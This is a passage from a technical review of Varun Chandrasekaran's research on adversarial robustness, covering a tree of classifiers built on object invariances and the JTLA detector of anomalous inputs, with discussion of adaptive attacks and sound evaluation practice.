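# Varun Chandrasekaran's research on adversarial robustness and the detection of anomalous inputs

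## What problem was this research trying to solve?

Varun Chandrasekaran is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. As a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison from 2016 to 2022, he co-wrote two papers on protecting classifiers (programs that label images or recordings) from inputs altered to fool them. "Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks for Increased Robustness" (2019) builds known facts about objects into a tree of classifiers. "A General Framework for Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers" (2021) presents JTLA, a detector that runs statistical tests on the inner layers of a deep neural network (DNN).

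By the time both papers were written, many defences had done well in the tests reported in their own papers, then failed when outside researchers designed attacks specifically for them. How a defence was tested therefore matters about as much as how it works.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the picture. Goodfellow and his coauthors also found that another classifier, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

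The attacker's problem is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mu(\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $F$ the classifier, $\delta$ the change and $\mu$ a perturbation norm, which measures the size of the change. The usual choices are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any one pixel, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ and the condition becomes $F(x+\delta)=t$. Testers often fix a budget $\epsilon$ for the change instead of minimising it, and count how often an attack succeeds within that budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 0.031 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or about 8 brightness steps out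 of 256.

These norms are a rough measure of whether two inputs look the same to a person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that they match real threats poorly, but keeps the convention because a classifier that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

Three attacks recur in this literature. All of them use the gradient of the classifier's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction, once:

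$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

It is quick and makes no attempt to find the smallest change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works. In its targeted $\ell_2$ form it minimises

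$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\big)$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw scores for each class. The second term falls as the target class overtakes its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake. A binary search sets the weight $c$.

### Sturdier classifiers, proofs and detectors

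One response is to make the classifier itself harder to fool, and the main method is adversarial training: generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Formally, the trainer chooses the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst allowed change,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\Big]$$

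and approximates the inner maximum with PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, report 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack for the best-known version, at the 0.031 budget. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean images, so 47% may sound poor, but it was the highest figure for any CIFAR-10 defence they examined. Chandrasekaran's classifier tree also belongs to this family.

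A second group of researchers tries to prove robustness for individual inputs. For each one, they compute a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. As Carlini and colleagues note, the guarantee covers only the inputs for which someone has computed it.

The remaining option is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. JTLA is a detector designed to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as well as adversarial ones. An OOD input is of a kind the classifier never trained on, such as a chest X-ray sent to a road-sign classifier, and may be submitted without any intent to cause harm. None of the available labels is right for it, so rejecting it is sensible, whereas an adversarially altered stop sign still has a correct label.

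The difference also affects what counts as evidence that a detector works. A fixed collection of OOD images can be a reasonable sample of the unusual inputs a system will meet by accident, but testing on a fixed collection of adversarial examples only shows how the detector performs against attackers who don't know about it.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) beat all ten detectors they tested from seven recent papers, though beating one required markedly more distortion. One detector gave the network an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector,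 more similar to JTLA, measured how typical an input's last hidden layer was for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial example as more typical than the original photograph 80% of the time.

A third case is a warning to testers. This detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack went badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A defender hoping for good news could have stopped there and published. They worked out that their loss function was hard to optimise, replaced it, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. (It was still the best of the ten: on CIFAR-10 it forced a change about five times larger, though one that people still could not see.)

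An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. The gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so gradient-based attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. To get around this, they used smooth approximations of components that had no usable gradient when computing gradients, and averaged over the randomness in random defences. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

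*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. But many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that broke another defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences and circumvented them all, including a statistical detector, *The Odds are Odd*. One of their techniques applies directly to detectors that monitor a network's inner layers. The attacker chooses a normal image from another class, then alters the input until its representation at some layer matches that image's. A year later, the JTLA paper tested its own detector with an adaptive attack, and how much that test shows depends on how strong the attack was.

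Between them, these researchers set out what a fair test needs:

- State what the attacker wants, how large a change is allowed and what the attacker knows. Assume knowledge of the whole defence, except for secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers.
- Attack the complete system with a loss function written for it. Against a detector, that means fooling the classifier and evading the detector at once.
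- Use strong iterative attacks, never FGSM alone, and try at least one attack that needs no gradient.
- Check the attack as well as the defence. A bigger budget should never lower the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably masked.
- Report accuracy on clean inputs and, for a detector, the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%.
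- Go beyond MNIST, where several detectors did far better than on CIFAR-10, and release the code.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a check in which researchers plant adversarial examples in a defence and see whether the attack finds them. This check would have flagged eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

Recent defences have not fared much better than older ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Experts chose which defences to attack, so the count is not a failure rate. The same team found 1,652 papers that seemed to concern defences, most of which have presumably never faced a serious outside attack. Many would be hard to test, since the team took 211 diverse defences with public code and could run the code from only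 46 papers. They then had language-model agents attack the working implementations. The best agent broke 21% of them, but the rest may still be vulnerable to attacks that agents could not carry out in early 2025.

Tests can also make newer defences look stronger than they are. Some defences add dummy classes to a classifier to absorb attacked inputs harmlessly. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that standard attack software severely overestimates the robustness of these defences, because it counts pushing an input into a dummy class as a success and stops. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on defences against the reconstruction of private training images.

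*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and randomized smoothing as defenses that survive, though with strong reservations about both, and lists no detectors. Adversarial training scales poorly, reduces accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over to other kinds of change. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by adding random noise to its inputs, but the certified radii are typically too small to cover even changes people cannot see.

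### Chandrasekaran's other work on adversarial examples

Chandrasekaran earned his first degree at Anna University in Chennai and a master's at New York University. His doctoral advisers at Wisconsin were Suman Banerjee and Somesh Jha. He is first author of the 2019 paper, which he still listed as an unpublished manuscript in his late-2022 CV. One of its co-authors, Nicolas Papernot, also helped write the 2019 evaluation guidelines. Chandrasekaran shares first authorship of the 2021 paper with Jayaram Raghuram. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, gave that paper a long talk, a slot for the top 3% of submissions. He published three more papers on adversarial examples in those years, and in all three he and his co-authors carry out attacks.

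In *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the attacker is the person to be protected. The method alters a user's photograph before upload so that a social network cannot recognise the face. Recognition services turn a face into a vector and match it to the nearest cluster of known faces, so the method pushes the vector away from the user's own cluster or towards someone else's. It computes the change on a stand-in model, then amplifies it. Altered pictures of Matt Damon fooled services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ in August 2018, and the same pictures still worked, to varying degrees, in August 2020. In a user study, 40% of those shown portraits said they would upload at least one altered version.

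When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried adversarial training as a countermeasure, accuracy on altered faces rose from 41.5% to 48.6%, but accuracy on clean faces fell from 60.1% to 48.2%. That loss is a deterrent to a platform, though perhaps not a lasting one, because the platform can retrain its model at any time while an uploaded photograph stays the same. The team calls the growing robustness of such models the most significant limitation of its work.

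In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019), Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues alter the scene an image shows instead of its pixels. They describe the scene by parameters $\theta$, such as an object's position and colour, and draw it with a differentiable renderer $R$. The attacker then seeks the smallest change $\pi$ to the scene that changes the output of the network $F$, so that $F(R(\theta+\pi))\neq F(R(\theta))$. On the resulting images, the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard image network, fell from 98.6% to 48.5%, while people still named the objects correctly 98% of the time. Retraining on such images raised accuracy to 95.0% on counterexamples made against the old network, but only to 87.9% on new ones made against the retrained network, a small example of how fixed test sets can overstate robustness. Systematically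 sampling large rotations lowered accuracy further, to 27.4%, but took about five times as many trials to find each useful image.

The third paper, *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), concerns voice authentication. Travers, Licollari and colleagues, including Chandrasekaran, argue that researchers had become too pessimistic because they studied the model in isolation. A real system processes sound in stages, and a defender can check each one. Against one attack, a simple filter at 7 kHz raised accuracy from 31.3% to 79.3%. The team then built an attack meant to pass both the checks and a human ear. The 119 valid listeners rated its samples "abnormal" only 1.46 percentage points less often than those of the baseline attack. The clearest view of robustness in these three papers is that it is a property of the whole system,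 not of the model alone.

Chandrasekaran says on his home page that he studies what private information people can infer by interacting with machine-learning models, which is a different topic from adversarial robustness. After a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, he became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, which lists him under computer security, privacy and information trust. Much of his work since has been on language models, including their factual errors and the watermarks meant to identify their output. In 2025, he returned to adversarial examples, using them with two colleagues to help a trained model forget selected data.

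## Can known facts about objects make a classifier harder to fool?

In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) assume that an attacker cannot change certain properties of an object, which they call invariances. A stop sign's shape is one example. Stickers may make a car misread the sign while people still recognise it, but if the attacker cuts the octagon down to a circle, it is arguably no longer a stop sign. Most defences don't use such facts and are designed only to keep the prediction constant within a small distance of the input, which usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted to build these facts into the classifier and avoid that loss of accuracy.

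### How the classifier tree works

If $S(x)$ is the shape of the object in input $x$, the shape invariance is the set of all pairs $(x,\tilde x)$ for which $S(x)=S(\tilde x)$. This invariance divides the labels into non-overlapping groups, such as circular signs and triangular signs. A root classifier predicts the group, and a leaf classifier predicts a label within it. A second invariance, such as the kind of road a sign stands on, can divide these groups further.

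The root has to be hard to fool. It can use data that the attacker cannot easily alter, such as readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, or it can use the same input as the leaves and be trained to be robust. An attacker who cannot fool the root can only change the label to another in the same group, so they cannot make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a circular speed-limit sign. If a group has only one label, an input from that group can be misclassified only if the root is wrong.

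Within a group, the team expects a larger certified radius, which they measure by randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classify them all and return the most common label. Suppose the top label wins a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up a share $p_B$. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

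$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Since nobody can measure the shares exactly, the method uses a cautious low estimate of $p_A$ and a high one of $p_B$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got 67% accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$.

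Fewer labels help because the runner-up may be among those removed. If the classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies as one circular sign, 30% as a triangular sign and 10% as another circular sign, the radius is $0.39\sigma$. Once the root has ruled out triangles, the runner-up is the other circular sign, with 10%, and the radius grows to $0.77\sigma$.

The team has two ways of making a leaf. In renormalization, they keep the original "flat" classifier, which covers every label, then discard the labels outside the group and rescale the remaining shares to add up to 1. Discarding labels can never shrink the margin, because the runner-up either stays or is replaced by a label with no larger share. Rescaling widens the margin further, to $1.07\sigma$ in the example, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues include that increase in the certificate. The smoothing theorem doesn't justify this, because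 rescaling two shares by the same factor cannot change which is larger. The guarantee therefore stays at $0.77\sigma$.

The alternative is to retrain a leaf classifier from scratch on its own labels. The new network produces different scores, so the runner-up label may score closer to the top label than before. On individual circular signs, retraining increased some radii about twentyfold but reduced many others. Renormalization gave gains of up to about sevenfold, though most were tiny. The team chose renormalization for the road-sign and speaker tests.

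An attacker needs to fool only one classifier on the input's path, so the whole tree is guaranteed only the smaller of two radii:

$$R_{\text{tree}}\ \ge\ \min(R_{\text{root}},\,R_{\text{leaf}})$$

A larger leaf radius does not by itself show that the tree is more robust than the flat classifier. In the example, a circular object could still be mistaken for a triangular one, because the root now has to separate the two shapes. The tree is more robust only if the root does this more reliably than the flat classifier does.

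### The toy proof

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also argue that invariances can remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in principle. They take up an artificial problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), in which Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off can be unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature of the input agrees with the label with probability $p$. Each of the many others follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, so it is only a weak clue, but the average of them all is almost always right. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ makes all the weak clues point the wrong way. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with natural accuracy (accuracy on clean inputs) of at least $1-\gamma$ then has adversarial accuracy (accuracy under attack) of at most

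$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

With $p=0.95$ and 99% natural accuracy, the cap is $19\times 0.01$, or 19%.

If the attacker cannot change $k$ of the weak features, the average of those $k$ features has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/k$, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k}\,\eta)$. For $\eta=0.5$ and $k=36$, that is $\Phi(3)$, or about 99.9%. A classifier that uses only those 36 features has the same accuracy with or without an attacker.

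The mathematics is sound, but the result depends entirely on the assumed limit on the attacker. The trade-off existed because the attacker could reverse the weak clues, and the proof assumes that enough of them are out of the attacker's reach. A second example, from cryptography, has the same structure. The first bit of each input reveals the label, and checking the label any other way requires a secret key. If the attacker may not flip the first bit, classification becomes trivial. Neither example shows whether real objects have features that an attacker cannot change.

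### Photographs and handwritten digits

The first experiments used groups that the team found in data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network mostly confused vehicles with other vehicles and animals with other animals, so the team split the ten classes into four vehicles and six animals. On MNIST, they clustered a small network's internal outputs, which put the digits 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the rest in the other. They trained the root and leaves adversarially, then attacked the root with PGD and, where that failed, attacked the leaves.

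| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, published benchmark | 83.99% | 44.72% |
| CIFAR-10, team's flat baseline | 83.68% | 38.77% |
| CIFAR-10, tree | 85.37% | 45.46% |
| MNIST, team's flat baseline | 98.79% | 87.13% |
| MNIST, tree | 97.51% | 84.72% |

The CIFAR-10 tree beat the team's own baseline by 6.69 percentage points, but it beat the published result for the same fast version of adversarial training by only 0.74 points, so much of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report 59.11% accuracy against an attacker restricted to one classifier in the tree, but a real attacker has no reason to limit themselves this way. Natural accuracy rose along with robustness but was still about ten points below that of an ordinary network.

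In the main table, the tree's adversarial accuracy on MNIST is 2.41 points below the baseline's 87.13%, and the team suggests that groups found by clustering may not suit the purpose. However, their appendix lists the baseline's adversarial accuracy as 82.35%, which would put the tree 2.37 points ahead. They do not explain the discrepancy, so I would not count MNIST for or against the method.

A separate study at Harvard tested whether fewer labels make a network more robust. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) merged classes of CIFAR-10 and retrained, repeating this with 20 random orderings of the classes. They counted only errors into or out of one chosen class, so that networks with fewer classes would not score better just because they had fewer possible errors. Going from ten classes to six barely helped, while going to four or two helped significantly.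 These results fit those for the tree's leaves rather well. The six-class animal leaf had 40.78% adversarial accuracy and the four-class vehicle leaf had 69.04%, though animals are also harder to tell apart.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per class, and designed attacks for the combination. With a ResNet-18 network at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget as the tree, the combination had 44.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.2% for a single network. The gain was larger with a small network under the $\ell_2$ norm, where the combination raised accuracy from 47.4% to 55.4%. Fewer labels seem to help, but only slightly in the setting closest to the tree's.

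Researchers have since made far larger gains without a tree. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the same budget used for the tree. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places that model fifth on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, so the best score is higher. RobustBench also uses a harder test than the tree faced. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that it evaluates every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and has tested 98 models from 2018 to 2024 in this category. The leading models use much larger networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tree helps. A tree of modern, well-trained classifiers might beat a flat classifier, but the 2019 results give little reason to expect a large difference.

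### Road signs

The road-sign test best illustrates the idea because the root uses LiDAR while the leaf classifiers use a camera. The team took recordings of a car driving around Karlsruhe from the public KITTI dataset and spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling signs by hand, which produced 3,138 signs with matching LiDAR readings. A root trained on the LiDAR data identified a sign's shape with 98.01% accuracy. Smoothed leaf classifiers then identified the sign from the camera image.

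The leaves' certified radii hardly grew. For circular signs, the mean rose from 1.083 to 1.090 at $\sigma=0.25$ and from 2.327 to 2.400 at $\sigma=1$. For triangular signs at the same settings, it rose from 1.107 to 1.127 and from 2.223 to 2.233. The team argues convincingly that the class closest to a circular sign is usually another circular sign, so ruling out other shapes doesn't remove it. In what they call a small-scale proof of concept, they also added location from map data, which narrowed circular signs to speed limits in some places, and the radii rose further.

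Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee, improved more. At $\sigma=0.25$ it rose from 77.74% to 79.25% for circles and from 71.60% to 76.45% for triangles. But the team measured these figures only on signs of the leaf's own shape. Over all signs, according to a footnote, the certified accuracy of the tree and the flat classifier is "comparable". The root sends about 2% of signs to the wrong leaf even without an attacker, which may have cancelled some of the gain. Heavier smoothing also lowered the tree's certified accuracy on circles, to 35.47% at $\sigma=1$.

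### Speakers

The largest improvement was in identifying speakers by voice. The team used 105,894 three-second clips from 1,172 people and grouped the speakers by gender. At $\sigma=0.025$, the mean radius rose from 0.1233 to 0.2554 for women and from 0.1351 to 0.2590 for men, while certified accuracy barely changed.

These are the radii of the leaves. The gender root works from the same audio, so an attacker who alters a clip can attack both classifiers at once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues smoothed the root to make it robust but do not report its radius, so the radius of the whole tree is unknown under their own minimum rule. If many speakers were most easily confused with someone of the other gender, the leaf radius would grow just because those difficult comparisons had moved to the root.

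The numbers themselves are also too large. Even if all $n$ noisy copies of an input receive the same label, the smoothing method can certify a radius of at most

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee. Cohen and colleagues normally use $n=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, for which the limit is about $3.8\sigma$. A mean over many inputs cannot exceed it.

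| Test | $\sigma$ | Mean radius, flat | Mean radius, leaf | Leaf radius divided by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals | 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.567 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.720 | 2.9 |
| Circular signs | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 4.4 |
| Triangular signs | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 4.5 |
| Female speakers | 0.025 | 0.123 | 0.255 | 10.2 |
| Male speakers | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.259 | 10.4 |

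The team does not state its sampling settings, so the exact limit for these tests is uncertain. This hardly matters for the speakers, because certifying even $10\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence would take around $10^{24}$ noisy copies of each recording. Rescaling the shares could have inflated the leaf figures, but it cannot explain the results for the flat speaker classifier, which involves no rescaling and whose radii already average 4.9 to 5.4 times $\sigma$. Leaving out the confidence bounds, or measuring the noise and the radius on different scales, could produce such values. Chandrasekaran and colleagues offer no explanation. Until someone recomputes the speaker radii, it would be unwise to treat them as guarantees or rely much on the doubling.

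### Attacks on cameras and LiDAR together

The road-sign tree depends on the attacker being unable to fool its LiDAR root. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put stickers on real signs and scanned them, and the measured shape did not change. This is good evidence that the root resists attacks that alter only a sign's appearance. They then attacked a LiDAR shape classifier by moving the measured points. They could make it report a triangle 98% of the time and a circle 91% of the time, but a diamond only 32% of the time. They estimate that on a real sign these changes would be dents or bulges of up to about one to three centimetres. They judged these perceptible and so outside the attacks they set out to stop. They did not test whether people notice them, and a driver might well miss a one-centimetre dent in a passing sign.

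In 2019 the team knew of no attack that fooled both sensors with small changes. Cao, Wang and colleagues demonstrated a joint attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which they describe as the first study of its kind. They agree that stickers barely affect LiDAR, so they changed the object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the LiDAR readings. For example, they adjusted the surface of a computer model of a traffic cone until driving software that combined both sensors no longer detected it, and the result looked like a slightly worn cone.

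The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object against two open-source driving systems. In simulation, a car running one of them hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. When Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an object and scanned it from a vehicle, the LiDAR system missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

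This attack hides an obstacle and does not change how a car reads a road sign, so it does not break the 2019 tree. But it weakens the assumption behind the LiDAR root, which is that an attacker can reach only the first sensor and the second is therefore safe. Someone willing to bend a sign could try to fool both the root and the leaf with one object.

Few researchers have examined this weakness. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only a small number target the combination of sensors. These attacks include objects that disrupt camera, LiDAR and radar at once, and false LiDAR signals made to agree with the camera image. Khan and colleagues also note a lack of defences that check whether the sensors agree. No outside group appears to have attacked the classifier tree.

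Other researchers have used known facts about objects in less rigid ways. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), a parallel proposal, adds features such as colour or shape groups to classification and reports better robustness on traffic signs. *PhySense*, a later defence for autonomous vehicles, combines many attributes of objects with the relations between them over time, so one misidentified shape need not determine the classification. Its developers tested it in simulations and on real drives, and report that it also withstood adaptive attacks.

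## How does JTLA decide that an input is anomalous?

JTLA relies on the hypothesis that an adversarial image looks unusual for the class the network predicts but ordinary for the class it came from. If an attacker gets the network to label a photograph of a cat as a dog, the animal in it should still look like a typical cat but an unusual dog. The photograph may not look unusual among photographs in general, so a test that ignores classes could miss it.

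Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), who introduced JTLA in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, look for this mismatch in the layer representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network outputs. The pixels have barely changed, so the early layers should still place the photograph among cats, while the last layer has to place it closer to dogs for the network to give that label. Miller and colleagues had used a similar hypothesis in 2019, as Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothesis is plausible but not guaranteed to hold, since an attacker who also targets the inner layers can try to make the representation typical of a dog in every layer.

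### The general procedure

The paper first sets out a general procedure with interchangeable parts. It requires a trained network and a set of labelled normal inputs that the network did not train on, but no examples of attacks. It has four steps:

1. At each layer, compute a test statistic, a number that grows as the input's representation departs from what is normal for a class. Do this for the predicted class and again for every class the input might really belong to. A ten-class network therefore has eleven statistics per layer.
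2. Normalize the statistics, because a value of 5 may be routine at one layer and extreme at another.
3. Combine the layers into one value for each of these comparisons, then combine those values into a single anomaly score.
4. Flag the input if its score reaches a threshold, which the operator sets according to the share of false alarms they can tolerate, such as 1%.

The comparison with the predicted class uses normal inputs that the network assigned to that class, whether correctly or not. Each of the other comparisons uses inputs that actually belong to the class being compared.

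### How earlier detectors fit the scheme

Raghuram and colleagues show that several earlier detectors are partial versions of this procedure. The table also includes the Trust score, a comparison method that measures confidence in a classifier's predictions.

| Detector | What it measures | How it reaches a score | Trains on anomalous examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the nearest class at each layer | Learned weighted sum over layers | Yes |
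| LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) | How many dimensions the data seem to fill around the input at each layer | Learned weighted sum over layers | Yes |
| Deep kNN | How many of the input's nearest neighbours belong to other classes | Empirical p-values | No |
| Odds | How the gaps between class scores respond to random noise | Standardized score, without using multiple layers | No |
| Gram matrices | How far correlations within each layer fall outside their normal range | Sum of rescaled deviations over layers | No |
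| Trust score | Distances to the dense regions of each class | Comparison of those distances | No |

The Mahalanobis detector treats each class at each layer as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Its statistic at layer $\ell$ is

$$M_\ell(x)=\min_c\,(x^{(\ell)}-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x^{(\ell)}-\mu_c)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the layer representation, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how far the data spread in each direction. It measures the distance to whichever class is closest, so it makes no use of the network's prediction. Raghuram and colleagues also doubt that such simple clouds describe the inner layers well, since these can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

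Mahalanobis and LID learn how much weight to give each layer by training a small classifier to tell normal inputs from known anomalies. This helps if future anomalies resemble the training examples, but an attacker can use a method that isn't among them. The other four detectors, like JTLA, learn only from normal data. The Gram detector was designed for OOD inputs, and its statistic could replace JTLA's in the first step.

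### Counting neighbours

For its test statistic, JTLA finds the $k$ normal inputs whose representations are closest to the new input's at a given layer and counts how many belong to each class. If $k_i$ of them belong to class $i$, the statistic is

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, and $\pi_i$ is the share of neighbours that normally come from class $i$ when the input belongs to the class under test. A class with no neighbours adds nothing to the sum. $T$ is zero when the counts match the normal shares, and it grows as they diverge. This is the standard likelihood-ratio test for counts in several categories. Deep kNN only separates neighbours in the class under test from all the others, whereas JTLA also uses the classes of those other neighbours.

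Take an invented example with three classes and $k=10$. The network predicts class 1, but at one layer the input has two neighbours from class 1, eight from class 2 and none from class 3. Inputs predicted as class 1 normally have neighbours in the shares (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), so

$$T_1=2\log\frac{2}{9}+8\log\frac{8}{0.5}\approx 19.2$$

For inputs that really belong to class 2, the normal shares are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which gives

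$$T_2=2\log\frac{2}{0.5}+8\log\frac{8}{9}\approx 1.8$$

The input is far more typical of class 2 than of the class the network chose. If class 3 has the matching shares (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), its statistic is about 25, so class 3 fits even worse than class 1.

Users of this version have to choose only one setting, the number of neighbours. Raghuram and colleagues set it to $n^{0.4}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of normal samples. For 8,000 samples, that gives 37 neighbours.

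Finding neighbours among very long vectors is slow, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. JTLA first shortens the vectors with a linear projection designed to keep nearby points together. In the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced one layer's vector from 65,536 numbers to 580 and a later layer's from 8,192 to 15. The team chose each length by testing how well the neighbours' labels still predicted an input's class. JTLA also uses an approximate neighbour search, which avoids comparing the input with every stored sample. With these shortcuts, it took 2.73 minutes per round of testing on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.08 for the Mahalanobis method and 142.94 for the Odds method.

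### From statistics to p-values

JTLA puts the layers on a common scale by turning each statistic into a p-value, the share of normal inputs that would look at least as unusual as the one being tested. If 1% of normal inputs have a statistic at least as large, the p-value is 0.01. JTLA estimates these shares directly from the normal data and averages the estimates over 100 random resamples.

JTLA can also compute a value for each pair of layers, which is the share of normal inputs that are at least as unusual at both layers. The CIFAR-10 experiments used eight layers, counting the input as one, so each comparison had 8 single-layer values and 28 pair values, or 36 in total. Strictly speaking, the pair values are not p-values. A true p-value falls below 0.05 for 5% of normal inputs, but with two independent layers the pair value would do so for about 20% of them.

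To combine the values, JTLA normally uses Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms:

$$\log q_{\text{Fisher}}=\sum_j \log q_j$$

In the textbook version, $-2$ times this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test if the tests are independent, which lets statisticians convert the sum back into a p-value. JTLA skips this conversion. This cannot change how the OOD score ranks inputs, but it could affect the adversarial score, which compares the sums for two classes.

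The alternative is the harmonic mean p-value, which depends mostly on the smallest values and works better when the tests are dependent. If three layers each have a p-value of 0.05, their harmonic mean is also 0.05, while the textbook Fisher's method gives about 0.006. Fisher's result is correct if the layers provide independent evidence, but 0.05 is correct if they all repeat the same evidence.

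A third option, aK-LPE (averaged localized p-value estimation using nearest-neighbour graphs), needs no separate aggregation step. It treats the statistics from all the layers as a single point $\mathbf t$ and calculates $G(\mathbf t)$, an average distance from that point to nearby points from normal inputs. The p-value is then

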